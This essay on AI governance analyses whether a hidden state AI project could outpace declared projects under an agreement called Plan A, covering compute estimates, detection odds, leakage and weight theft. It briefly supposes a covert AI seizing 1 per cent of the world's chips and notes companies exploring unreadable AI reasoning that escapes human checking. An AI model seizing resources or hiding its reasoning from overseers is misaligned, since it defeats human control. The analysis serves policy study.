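Suppose a government signs an agreement but hides some of its chips before inspectors count them. How much this matters depends on what it can build before somebody finds the project or the declared projects build the same thing first. The most detailed attempt to work this out is the covert-project model behind the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. *Plan A* concludes that a hidden rival would probably be too slow. That conclusion depends heavily on how much AI research slows down when researchers have less compute, which nobody knows well.

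### What secrecy costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek already has less compute than its American competitors. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem is bans on advanced chips and has never been money. But DeepSeek can buy weaker chips legally, rent others and hire openly. A covert project could not safely do any of this once a chip register was running.

Such a project would be small only compared with the declared projects of its time. With 500,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed, it could complete about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, whereas few models had taken even 10²⁵ FLOP to train by 2025.

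Its chips would also wear out, and it could not replace them. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty processors caused 148 interruptions and faulty memory caused another 72. TrendForce reports that, at this rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault each year. If all those faults were permanent, 39 per cent of a hidden stock would still work after ten years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses an illustrative rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about six years, which would leave 17 per cent working after ten years.

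The true losses may be lower, because engineers can fix some faults by restarting a machine or changing a part. They may also be higher, because Meta's chips were fairly new. A member of MIRI's team lists wear as one reason to expect the hidden stock to shrink, but knows of no good estimate.

A secret project would have trouble recruiting. Its members could not publish or change jobs, and perhaps could not leave the site, so many of the few hundred people who matter most might refuse to join. The project would also struggle to use other people's AI in their place. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors points out that inspectors would monitor inference in declared data centres. A covert team would therefore find it very hard to use the expert-level AIs there for its research unnoticed.

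Lack of revenue matters less, at least to a large state. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consulting company's guide to the scenario, reports that 2,800 H100-equivalents cost roughly $18 million in the story's first year of regulation. At that price, 500,000 would cost about $3.2 billion and 1.5 million about $9.6 billion, before buildings, electricity and a smuggler's profit. A private company without customers would find this much harder to afford. It would also lose the user complaints and corrections that help developers improve their models.

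A secret project would divide its staff as well as its machines. If each team knew only its own part of the work, a defector could reveal less, but it would be harder to notice that two teams were making the same mistake. Large tests would also be difficult because the project could run them only on its own chips. A test that used most of those chips would delay the rest of the research, while a company with thirty times as many chips could run thirty such tests at once.

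### What a secret project gains

Plan A's declared projects would pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, but a covert rival could continue past that level.

The rival could also skip safety work, but this would do little to make up for having a thirtieth of the chips. In one of the alternative futures that Hamamoto describes, American companies say they could spend 20 per cent of their compute on safety research and still move faster than China. A rival that spent nothing on safety, instead of 20 per cent, would have 1.25 times as much compute for everything else. It would also be more likely to lose control of whatever it built.

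A covert project could gain more by using all of its chips for research, since AI companies use many of theirs to serve customers. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, includes in its policy wish list a rule that companies devote 80 per cent of their compute to customers and 20 per cent to research. If a company followed this rule, a covert project with a thirtieth of its chips would have a sixth of its research compute.

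The rival could read whatever the declared projects published, which under Plan A would be nearly everything about their methods. The next section discusses how much of this it could use. The AI Futures Project wants to find ways to encourage methods that work only at large scale, since these would help the declared projects but not a hidden one. Kokotajlo says that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, slowing the declared projects would leave a hidden one with less to copy.

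Stealing a finished model would be even better for the rival, because it would get the result of all that compute without owning the chips. In the scenario, the parties resume training in January 2030, after they become confident that they can prevent theft. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether anyone could know this so early. It adds that the date could slip without harming the plan, but that the parties must eventually agree on whether theft is possible.

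### How many chips it might have

Several figures for Plan A's hidden stock seem to conflict. They are easier to compare as shares of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029.

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80 per cent interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Stock in the scenario's covert-project branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
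| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80 per cent interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Figure that Scott Alexander reports | 1.5% | 3 million |

The interval and the median, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimate how much China could divert, without allowing for later detection. The 500,000 is the project's stock in one branch of the story. It falls within the interval but is only a third of the median, so that branch is more favourable to the regime than Plan A's own central estimate. Alexander attributes the 1.5 per cent to the project, but Hamamoto notes that in the scenario itself, each side becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

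Estimates from outside the project are similar. Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster at about a million chips, the number that investigators might fail to trace today. That would be half a per cent of the scenario's total for 2029. The MIRI team member's guess is lower, at 10,000 to 500,000 chips.

The rival's handicap also depends on what it is compared with. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is one four-hundredth of the world's compute in 2029. About half of that compute is used for AI research and development, so the rival would have one two-hundredth of the research total. The gap with any single company is much smaller. In a reply under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an author puts it at about thirtyfold, compared with what the leading companies had before the deal. That ratio would fit a company with 15 million H100-equivalents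 if the rival had 500,000, or 45 million if the rival had 1.5 million.

The thirtyfold figure seems better for estimating how long a rival would take to repeat what one leading company could have done alone. The two-hundredfold figure is more relevant if companies learn from one another's published research, because the rival then competes with the whole field.

### From compute to speed

With a thirtieth of the compute, a project would not necessarily move at a thirtieth of the speed. Researchers also need ideas, and an idea does not become less useful because its owner has fewer chips. A simple model captures this with an exponent, a:

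rival's speed ÷ leader's speed = (rival's compute ÷ leader's compute)ᵃ

If the exponent a is 1, halving the compute halves the speed, and if a is 0, compute makes no difference. If a is 0.4, a value chosen for illustration, a rival with 1/200 of the leader's compute moves at about 1/8 of the leader's speed.

The AI Futures Project's own estimate is much less favourable to the rival. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute. The 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8 times slower. In the simple model, slowdowns of 6, 3.5 and 8 times correspond to exponents of 0.78, 0.54 and 0.90.

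| Exponent | Slowdown with 10 times less compute | With 30 times less | With 200 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.54 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 18 |
| 0.78 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 22 | 120 |

Part of the difference may come from whether people or AI do the research. When people do it, a shortage of chips slows their experiments but doesn't reduce the number of researchers. Once AI does it, the same chips run both the researchers and the experiments, so a shortage affects both. An exponent near 0.4 might suit the years before automation, and a higher one the years after. The right-hand columns also extrapolate from an estimate for a tenfold gap to much larger gaps, where nobody has tested it.

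These slowdowns can be used to check the claim in *Introducing Plan A* that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Hamamoto reports an estimate by Eli Lifland, another of the plan's authors, that in an unrestrained race about a year would pass between AI that automates programming and AI capable of taking over. A rival with 30 times less compute would need 14 years at the project's best guess, and between 6 and 22 across its interval. *Introducing Plan A* may have calculated its figure differently, but the result is similar. At an exponent of 0.4, the rival would need only four years. If the rival had 1.5 million H100-equivalents to the leading company's 15 million, a tenfold gap, the best guess would fall to six years.

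Whether the rival would win also depends on how long the declared projects hold back. Lifland's median estimate is that they would take about six years to make the same climb under Plan A. In that case, a rival with one-thirtieth of their compute would overtake them if the exponent were below 0.53, just under the bottom of the interval. If they took ten years, that threshold would rise to 0.68, well inside the interval. A longer slowdown gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but the declared projects would then stay ahead of a hidden rival only if progress depended more strongly on compute.

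Chip wear, by contrast, would slow a secret project, and it hurts slow projects most. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year and the exponent were 0.78, a project that needed six years at its initial speed would take about eight. One that needed 14 years would never finish, because its shrinking stock of chips would do less than 14 years' worth of work at the initial speed, however long it ran. At an exponent of 0.4, wear would add only a few months to a four-year project. So wear is a real obstacle if the estimate of compute's importance is right, but it offers almost no protection if that estimate is much too high.

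Slow projects also have to stay hidden for longer. If the chance of discovery were roughly 10 per cent a year, as it was for known secret weapons programmes, a four-year project would have a 66 per cent chance of escaping discovery, and a 14-year project a 23 per cent chance.

### The authors' odds and their doubts

Under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one author gives about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly weakened by then. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of victory, and its conclusion that the strategy would not be worth trying.

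The conclusion seems too quick. A government whose covert project is slow but undetected has lost some money but kept its place in the agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, which the paper gives about even odds, that government would have a team that had never stopped work. It might therefore keep the project as insurance, even if it thought the project had little chance of winning outright.

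Another objection is that China could gain from cheating whatever happened to its hidden project, because the agreement would slow American progress. But that is more a reason to sign than to cheat, since China would get this benefit by signing alone and would risk losing it if the United States found the project.

A covert project might also have a smaller aim than superintelligence, such as designing weapons with AI, and a calculation of the time needed to reach superintelligence doesn't cover that risk. The AI Futures Project has not decided whether the two countries should agree to limit such weapons. A violator of an agreement might gain a military advantage by developing them in secret, but an open arms race could result without one.

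The paper attributes most of the uncertainty in its estimate of a sixfold slowdown to not knowing how fast AI software is improving today. It also calls for better ways to limit how much a rival could learn by imitating a stronger AI model's answers.

One author is very confident that by 2040 the parties would know that no covert project existed, but this relies on future technology such as lie detectors. Without such technology, the author still thinks, with less confidence, that they would very probably find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. The 80,000 Hours summary says that a project on smuggled chips "couldn’t keep pace with the transparent projects", but the model supports only the weaker claim that it probably couldn't.

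### The human brain as a counterexample

A large advantage in chips may not be decisive, because human intelligence runs on modest hardware. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that running a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what one H100 provides. On that assumption, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million simulated brains. About a hundred chips could run one brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months. The project could then train 10,000 copies, each in a different field.

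On the reader's assumption, those first 25 years take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the 10²⁴ that MIRI's agreement allows for a training run. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, so the exact figure means little. But AI companies have done many training runs more than ten times as large, so if the assumption is roughly right, they have enough computing power but lack the method. A newborn's brain also starts with a structure that evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows how much work it would take to find an equivalent.

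One Plan A author replies that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The author would worry more if neuroscience advanced, or if there were reason to expect much more effort on the problem under Plan A.

The plan itself seems to provide such a reason. From the mid-2030s, Alexander expects millions to billions of expert-level AIs to work on alignment and nearly every other problem, including disease. Some of them would presumably study the brain. Regulators could forbid research on more efficient learning methods, but a discovery about how people form memories might be hard to classify.

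Different hardware could produce a similar surprise. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects computers that use physical processes directly, instead of simulating them with digital arithmetic, to become six to ten orders of magnitude more efficient. The reader expects them to gain ground between 2030 and 2035 and to run a model like today's best on about 20 watts. The forecast is very optimistic for a technology still in the laboratory, but if even part of it came true, a register of conventional AI chips would miss the most important machines.

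Together, these two possibilities make it unwise to rely for several decades on any calculation based on chip counts, though neither shows that a hidden project would succeed soon.

### If the deal comes late

The later an agreement starts, the less progress a hidden project still has to make. In Plan A's scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI automates programming. One of its authors writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that things look very good with that timing and would look even better with an earlier start, but that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins once programming is automated or later.

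The slowdowns for a rival with 30 times less compute illustrate why. The first column below gives the time a leading company working at full speed would still have needed when the deal began.

| Leader's remaining work | Rival's time, exponent 0.4 | Rival's time, exponent 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 4 years | 14 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 7 years |
| 3 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
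| 1 month | 4 months | 14 months |

A deal that began with three months of work left would give much less protection than promised in Plan A, even at the project's best guess for the exponent, and almost none at the lower exponent. The rival would also start with better tools, since a government could keep copies of the models that its companies had trained legally. The rival would already be using AI to improve AI, the feedback loop that Forethought describes, though having few chips would slow this down.

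Automation would also remove some of the disadvantages of secrecy. AI workers cannot leave the building or contact journalists, and their operators can read everything they write and erase their memories. A few loyal scientists could direct thousands of them.

The timing looks tight. In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029, and AI research would be fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervened. But in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation was the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal that starts in 2029 would come after the point at which his co-author starts to worry.

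### If everyone else has stopped

Under MIRI's halt, a hidden project would not have to overtake anyone. Kokotajlo's team calls its version of an indefinite halt Plan S. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one author says that 100,000 hidden chips might bring a strategic advantage under Plan S but would bring little under Plan A. The author imagines that by 2040, talks about restarting AI development have made no progress, while a covert project has improved its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

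That would take an improvement of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, similar to the 1.5-fold rate that small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. After a hundredfold gain, 100,000 chips could do work that takes 10 million today. Hardware is the weakest part of the scenario, because at the 9 per cent failure rate only about 39,000 of the chips would remain by 2040. The reader who proposed the halt thinks chips mostly break after about five years of use, which would leave hardly any.

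This reader wants governments to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and expects a covert project to fare badly afterwards. The reader puts the chance that espionage would uncover it above 70 per cent. Governments that had just destroyed their own chip industries would then very likely bomb it. If a hidden team did build a very capable AI, it would still need robots, factories and more chips to gain power from it, and other countries would notice these being built because so few would exist.

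Under Plan A those assets would already exist. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, along with many robots. If a hidden project built an AI good enough to seize even 1 per cent of those chips, it would gain 600 million, or 1,200 times the stock it had been hiding. Plan A makes a covert project less likely to get ahead, but gives it more to capture if it does. But the declared projects would have expert-level AIs to help defend the data centres, whereas nobody would have such AIs under a halt.

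According to the source of the 2040 example, it is not obvious which plan would work better. That probably depends on how long the halt lasts. Over five years, a project with 100,000 chips and slow algorithmic progress would have little chance under either plan. A thirty-year halt would work only if almost all of the hidden chips were found or wore out.

### A supervised shadow project

Governments that stopped all frontier research would gradually lose the ability to judge what a hidden team could do. Some people have therefore suggested to MIRI that the international authorities run a shadow project. A closely supervised team would receive only as many chips as a covert one might have, and its progress would show how worried people should be about secret projects.

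The member of MIRI's team who discusses the idea sometimes sees it as ordinary security practice, like a company paying people to attack its own systems. At other times he sees it as a plan to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities might build the dangerous system themselves while trying to estimate how close an imaginary rival was. He also points out that if international supervision could make this research safe, governments would not need a halt and could let development continue under common safety rules.

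A rough comparison supports his concern. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project exists, and that an unsupervised shadow project would be as likely as a hidden one to cause a disaster. The shadow project would certainly exist, so it would add ten times as much risk. Supervision would have to make it more than ten times safer to bring its risk below that of the project it was meant to study. The information could still be worth having if it led governments to tighten their limits in time, and if this prevented more danger than the shadow project created.

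The shadow team's results would also be hard to interpret. If speed scales with compute to the power of 0.78, a real hidden team with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would move about 2.4 times as fast as a shadow team with 500,000. The hidden team might also have better researchers or luck, so a lack of progress by the shadow team would be weak evidence of safety. If the shadow team succeeded, it would produce the kind of method that governments were trying to keep from spreading, and its staff would know how the method worked.

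A narrower version of the shadow project looks safer. The team could measure how little hardware it needs to reproduce the abilities of existing models, and never try to build a more capable one. Governments would learn how fast the hardware requirement was falling, although the more efficient methods would still be valuable to a thief. Under Plan A there would be less need for any shadow project, because regulators could see from the declared projects what current methods can do with far more compute than a hidden team would have. They would lose part of that guide during the pause in the late 2030s, when a hidden project could move beyond the level at which the declared ones had stopped.

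## Whether a joint project could stay ahead if monitoring fails

If inspectors miss a covert project, the declared developers still have far more chips, researchers and money. Bostrom's fallback argument is that they would finish first anyway. To do so, they have to use these resources to move faster, keep the rival from learning too much of what they discover, and have enough time left to make their system safe.

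### Three forms of joint project

In a merged laboratory, several states would put their chips and researchers into one organisation that builds one set of models. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the Multinational AGI Consortium, which researchers proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds that people use the phrase for five concepts and don't agree on what the organisation would do.

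Plan A proposes linked national projects, in which existing companies keep building their own models under shared rules. Nobody would have to merge staff or agree on a single design.

An alliance could also leave a rival out. In the usual version, a group of democracies led by the United States tries to build superintelligence before China does. No such project exists, but governments are already forming blocs around AI. Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase* reports that in August 2026 Washington was preparing to make countries choose between Pax Silica (its own partnership on chips, energy and minerals) and a China-backed AI organisation that 29 countries had founded in July.

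The joint project's main rival depends on who joins. If the United States and China both take part, the main danger is a covert project with perhaps 1 per cent of the world's chips. If China is left out, it can race openly with about an eighth of the world's compute, while the alliance would have seven times as much. In the simple model, where research speed scales with compute raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.78, China would need 2.2 to 4.6 years to match one year of the alliance's progress, provided that it could not add chips, steal methods or attack.

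Katzke and Futerman think an attack on the project is a serious possibility. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, other nuclear powers have reason to strike the project before it finishes, because its success could make their deterrent worthless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. An alliance that excludes other powers might still win, but it would lose the main attraction of Bostrom's fallback, that any rival had to stay small.

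### What pooling would bring

Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a project the United States could mount on its own. It assumes that the government would consolidate the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year today. By the end of 2027, the project could have around 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

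The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find this much power, because the new gas-fired plants due in 2027 will have more capacity than that and the law lets officials give urgent orders priority.

This would be 54 times the 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's covert-project branch and 18 times the median estimate of 1.5 million. Adding China's chips would not increase the total much. China's membership would matter mainly because it would remove the largest possible rival.

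Much of the 27 million comes from chips that companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring its growth forward by about a year. The extra spending would increase that gain to about two years. In the simple model, 4.5 times as much compute would make research 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast. Researchers in a merged laboratory would also not have to rediscover methods that another company had kept secret, although nobody seems to have measured how much effort they spend on this now.

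Money cannot shorten every step. Developers run a series of trials before a very large training run, and each trial takes time. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than expected. Their estimate also assumes peaceful trade with Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, although a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project.

### How a lead buys safety

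*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

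Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e) × s. The highest level of safety the front-runner can afford is therefore:

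s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, a front-runner whose lead is at least as large as the enmity between rivals can take every precaution and still win. This is the best argument for a joint project that is far ahead. But in the same model, a project that is only slightly ahead has a strong reason to be careless.

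Mergers also lower the risk of disaster by reducing the number of teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. Halving the enmity among five teams would lower the risk about as much as merging them into two.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the model to a winner that promises to give away part of its prize. If it gives away half, and the losers regard those gifts as only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls by 44 per cent. A front-runner facing an enmity of 0.5 would then need a lead of 0.28, instead of 0.5, to be completely safe. A joint project could presumably get a similar effect by promising outsiders a share of its benefits. But outsiders would have to believe the promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge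 that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety only slows a project down, which Brundage doubts. In comments quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, he points out that customers may reward careful companies, and that safety and capability may go together in systems that work closely with people. If he is right, even a narrow lead is less dangerous than it appears in the table.

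### A lead of unknown size

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same assumptions as before, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability. This would count against monitoring, since inspections might show two rivals that they were nearly level.

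A later model, in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), is more favourable to monitoring. In it, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn that they are close. Overall, the race is generally less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. A joint project with many times its rival's compute should be far ahead, so it would probably benefit if both sides could see the gap.

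If monitoring has failed, the joint project cannot tell how far ahead it is. A covert project can read about the declared projects, but they can only guess how far it has got, or whether it exists. Suppose the joint project thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything from one to five years. A one-year pause would be safe, but a two-year pause would carry a 25 per cent chance of letting the rival pass, and a three-year pause a 50 per cent chance. If the joint project knew its lead was four years, it could pause for three and still be ahead.

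The fallback of outpacing secret rivals still depends partly on monitoring. A front-runner could use more of its lead if it had even poor intelligence about how large a secret project could be. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division to track adversaries' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of the model's weights.

### Whether a joint project would be too slow

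Brundage's objection to a highly secretive effort depends on recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how hard an AI system is to improve. If recalcitrance is low, an isolated team might reach superintelligence in a year or two. If progress is slow and incremental, the team would have to work without outside ideas for many years, and its own ideas would have more time to leak. Few good researchers would accept isolation for that long, and a lead of a year or two would matter less at the end.

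Progress so far looks more like the slog Brundage describes, since today's models combine dozens of separate innovations. That could change once AI does most of the research. His objection applies mainly to a secret, merged laboratory, because linked projects that publish their methods lose much less if the work takes decades.

A software developer commenting on *Superintelligence 28* wrote that, in his experience, the best software comes from small teams whose members know each other well, share a language and work in one office. An international project reminded him of the large software projects that finish late and over budget, if they finish at all. He suggested that one core team write the software while outside teams study it and look for flaws, as engineers did for the space shuttle.

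Large scientific collaborations have a mixed record. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start the reactor in 2016, but in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. President Reagan proposed in 1984 that the United States build a space station within a decade, but the first part of what became the International Space Station did not reach orbit until 1998. But after Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator in 1993, CERN completed its Large Hadron Collider and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, ahead of a smaller American machine.

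One likely reason for the difference is that ITER's members build most of the parts themselves, so a delay in one country holds up the others, whereas CERN has a strong central laboratory and a common budget. The space station also shows that a country excluded from a joint project can build its own. American law has largely prevented NASA from working with China since 2011, and China now has its own space station.

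All three projects built huge machines with many custom parts. Training an AI model mostly takes chips that companies already manufacture in bulk, so ITER's delays may be a poor guide to how a joint AI project would go. Bureaucracy is probably a greater danger to such a project than construction delays.

How much a joint project could slow down and still stay ahead depends on how strongly research speed depends on compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a rival with 30 times less compute would move 14 times more slowly than a leading company. If bureaucracy slowed a joint project to a third of that company's speed, the project would still be nearly five times as fast as the rival. But if research speed scaled with compute to the power of 0.4, the same slowdown would leave the project only 1.3 times as fast. Plan A largely avoids this problem because the companies stay separate,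 though they would need permission for much of what they do.

### Pausing spends the lead

When a project pauses to work on safety, its lead shrinks as fast as its rival advances. If a covert project advances at 12 per cent of the joint project's normal speed, it would gain only about four months' worth of the joint project's work during a three-year pause. A large rival that works at the joint project's normal speed would gain the full three years.

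A joint project therefore loses little by pausing if the only rival still working is small, but an alliance that excludes major rivals loses a lot. Under Plan A, a pause would also end any lead that American companies had over Chinese ones, since both could advance to the same ceiling. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of companies might be able to build superintelligence, instead of one or two.

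Giving up a lead can still be rational. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle. In one possible outcome, the leader races a certain distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. It can let the rival catch up because the rival will then have the same reason to stop.

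Both firms pause only if the risk of disaster is high enough. If the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pausing more likely, but the firms may still race even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A covert project is an extreme case of such hiding. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

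### Four ways to handle research secrets

The calculations so far assume that the rival has to make its own discoveries, but it could also copy the joint project's. Plan A compares four arrangements that differ in who may see the research.

Under total research transparency, the proposal's preferred option, the public could see nearly all AI research, including algorithms, code and experiments. The weights and much of the training data would stay inside secure research data centres, where anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on the newest models. Separate data centres would serve customers, using only approved models.

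Limiting the information leaving the research centres to about one megabyte a second would help to protect the model weights. This would not be enough by itself, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which a thief who controlled the whole connection could send out in 12 days. But the system would log everything that left and copy it to a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research. If the thief could use only 1 per cent of the connection for this, the theft would take about three years.

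Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave once both sides had approved them, and model weights could move to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers could also go home, and most leaks would probably come from people who remember what they have seen.

Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside, and only the weights would leave. This is close to the isolated project that Bostrom described in 2014. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely, because even a written report might contain hidden information.

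The fourth arrangement bans large-scale AI research, so there would be few new secrets to protect. This ban is part of Plan S, the indefinite halt, though the scenario for Plan A also includes about six months of it in 2029.

### How much leakage would cost

Plan A offers very rough guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It says it would like security experts to make better guesses. Some progress would not leak even under total transparency because it comes from large datasets that would stay secret.

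Suppose a covert project has 200 times less compute than the joint project, and the speed of discovery scales with compute to the power of 0.4. The covert project then makes discoveries at about 12 per cent of the joint project's speed. If 67 per cent of the joint project's discoveries also leak to it, it makes 79 per cent as much progress each year, and after five years its methods are about one year behind. If only 14 per cent leak, they are about 3.7 years behind.

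The rival also has only a thirtieth as many chips. The last two columns below combine this with its poorer methods to show how many times less it could do overall.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Behind in methods after 5 years | Total handicap if methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Total handicap if they improve 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 1 year | 46 times | 95 times |
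| Filtered transparency | 47% | 2 years | 69 times | 290 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 3.7 years | 130 times | 1,700 times |

Openness reduces the rival's total handicap about threefold when methods improve slowly and about 18-fold when they improve quickly. This supports Plan A's combination of policies. Plan A considers it extremely difficult to keep algorithms secret from a determined state, so it favors preventing the discovery of powerful new methods and relying mainly on an advantage in compute.

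The speed of the covert project's own research matters less than leakage. If it moved at 7 per cent of the joint project's speed instead of 12, it would be 1.3 years behind with 67 per cent leakage and 3.9 years behind with 14 per cent. A regime that had already confined its rival to a few chips would gain more from reducing leaks than from slowing the rival further.

This simple calculation probably overestimates the rival. Some of the rival's own discoveries would duplicate what it copied, and some leaked methods would need far more chips than it had. The joint project's hardware would also grow under Plan A, while the rival's hidden stock could only shrink. But a flat percentage may understate the leak if the most important ideas are also the easiest to remember. A method that a departing researcher could explain in ten minutes might be worth more than all the datasets left behind.

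### Theft of the weights

All of Plan A's research arrangements require very strong protection for the weights. A 5 per cent chance of a successful theft each year would mean about a 40 per cent chance of at least one theft in ten years.

Plan A says that the theft of a model's weights would greatly speed up covert projects and increase misuse, but would not necessarily be fatal. This seems right while the declared projects keep advancing. A thief with a thirtieth of the chips could run only a thirtieth as many copies of the model, and would fall behind again as newer versions replaced it. A theft during a pause would be more serious, because the stolen model would still be the best in the world and the thief could start improving it immediately. Plan A also says that protecting the weights will probably be essential once AI matches the best human experts.

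Current security is not good enough to protect a joint project's lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible national project, describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly from China. Companies do not fix the problem themselves because protection against the best state hackers would slow them down and let competitors overtake them (IFP, 2025). A joint project with a comfortable lead would face less of this pressure, but it would employ people from several governments that spy on one another.

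### Openness or secrecy

Plan A favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which AI capabilities and methods are too dangerous. If the research were secret, the only experts who understood it would work for the companies being regulated. Publication would let academics and competitors check what the companies told regulators, and let many more people search the records for violations.

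Openness would also weaken the motive to race. Many researchers would like AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text, so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions. But each company has a reason to explore unreadable forms of reasoning that might work better, in case a competitor explores them first. If every discovery became public immediately, a company would gain little by exploring them first, and it could see that its competitors were not exploring them either.

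Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation group METR, describes how outside experts have to work without such openness. METR recently assessed the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models. Its staff had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group could discuss the answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the plans. The author likes total transparency but expects governments to settle for less, because total transparency would destroy valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

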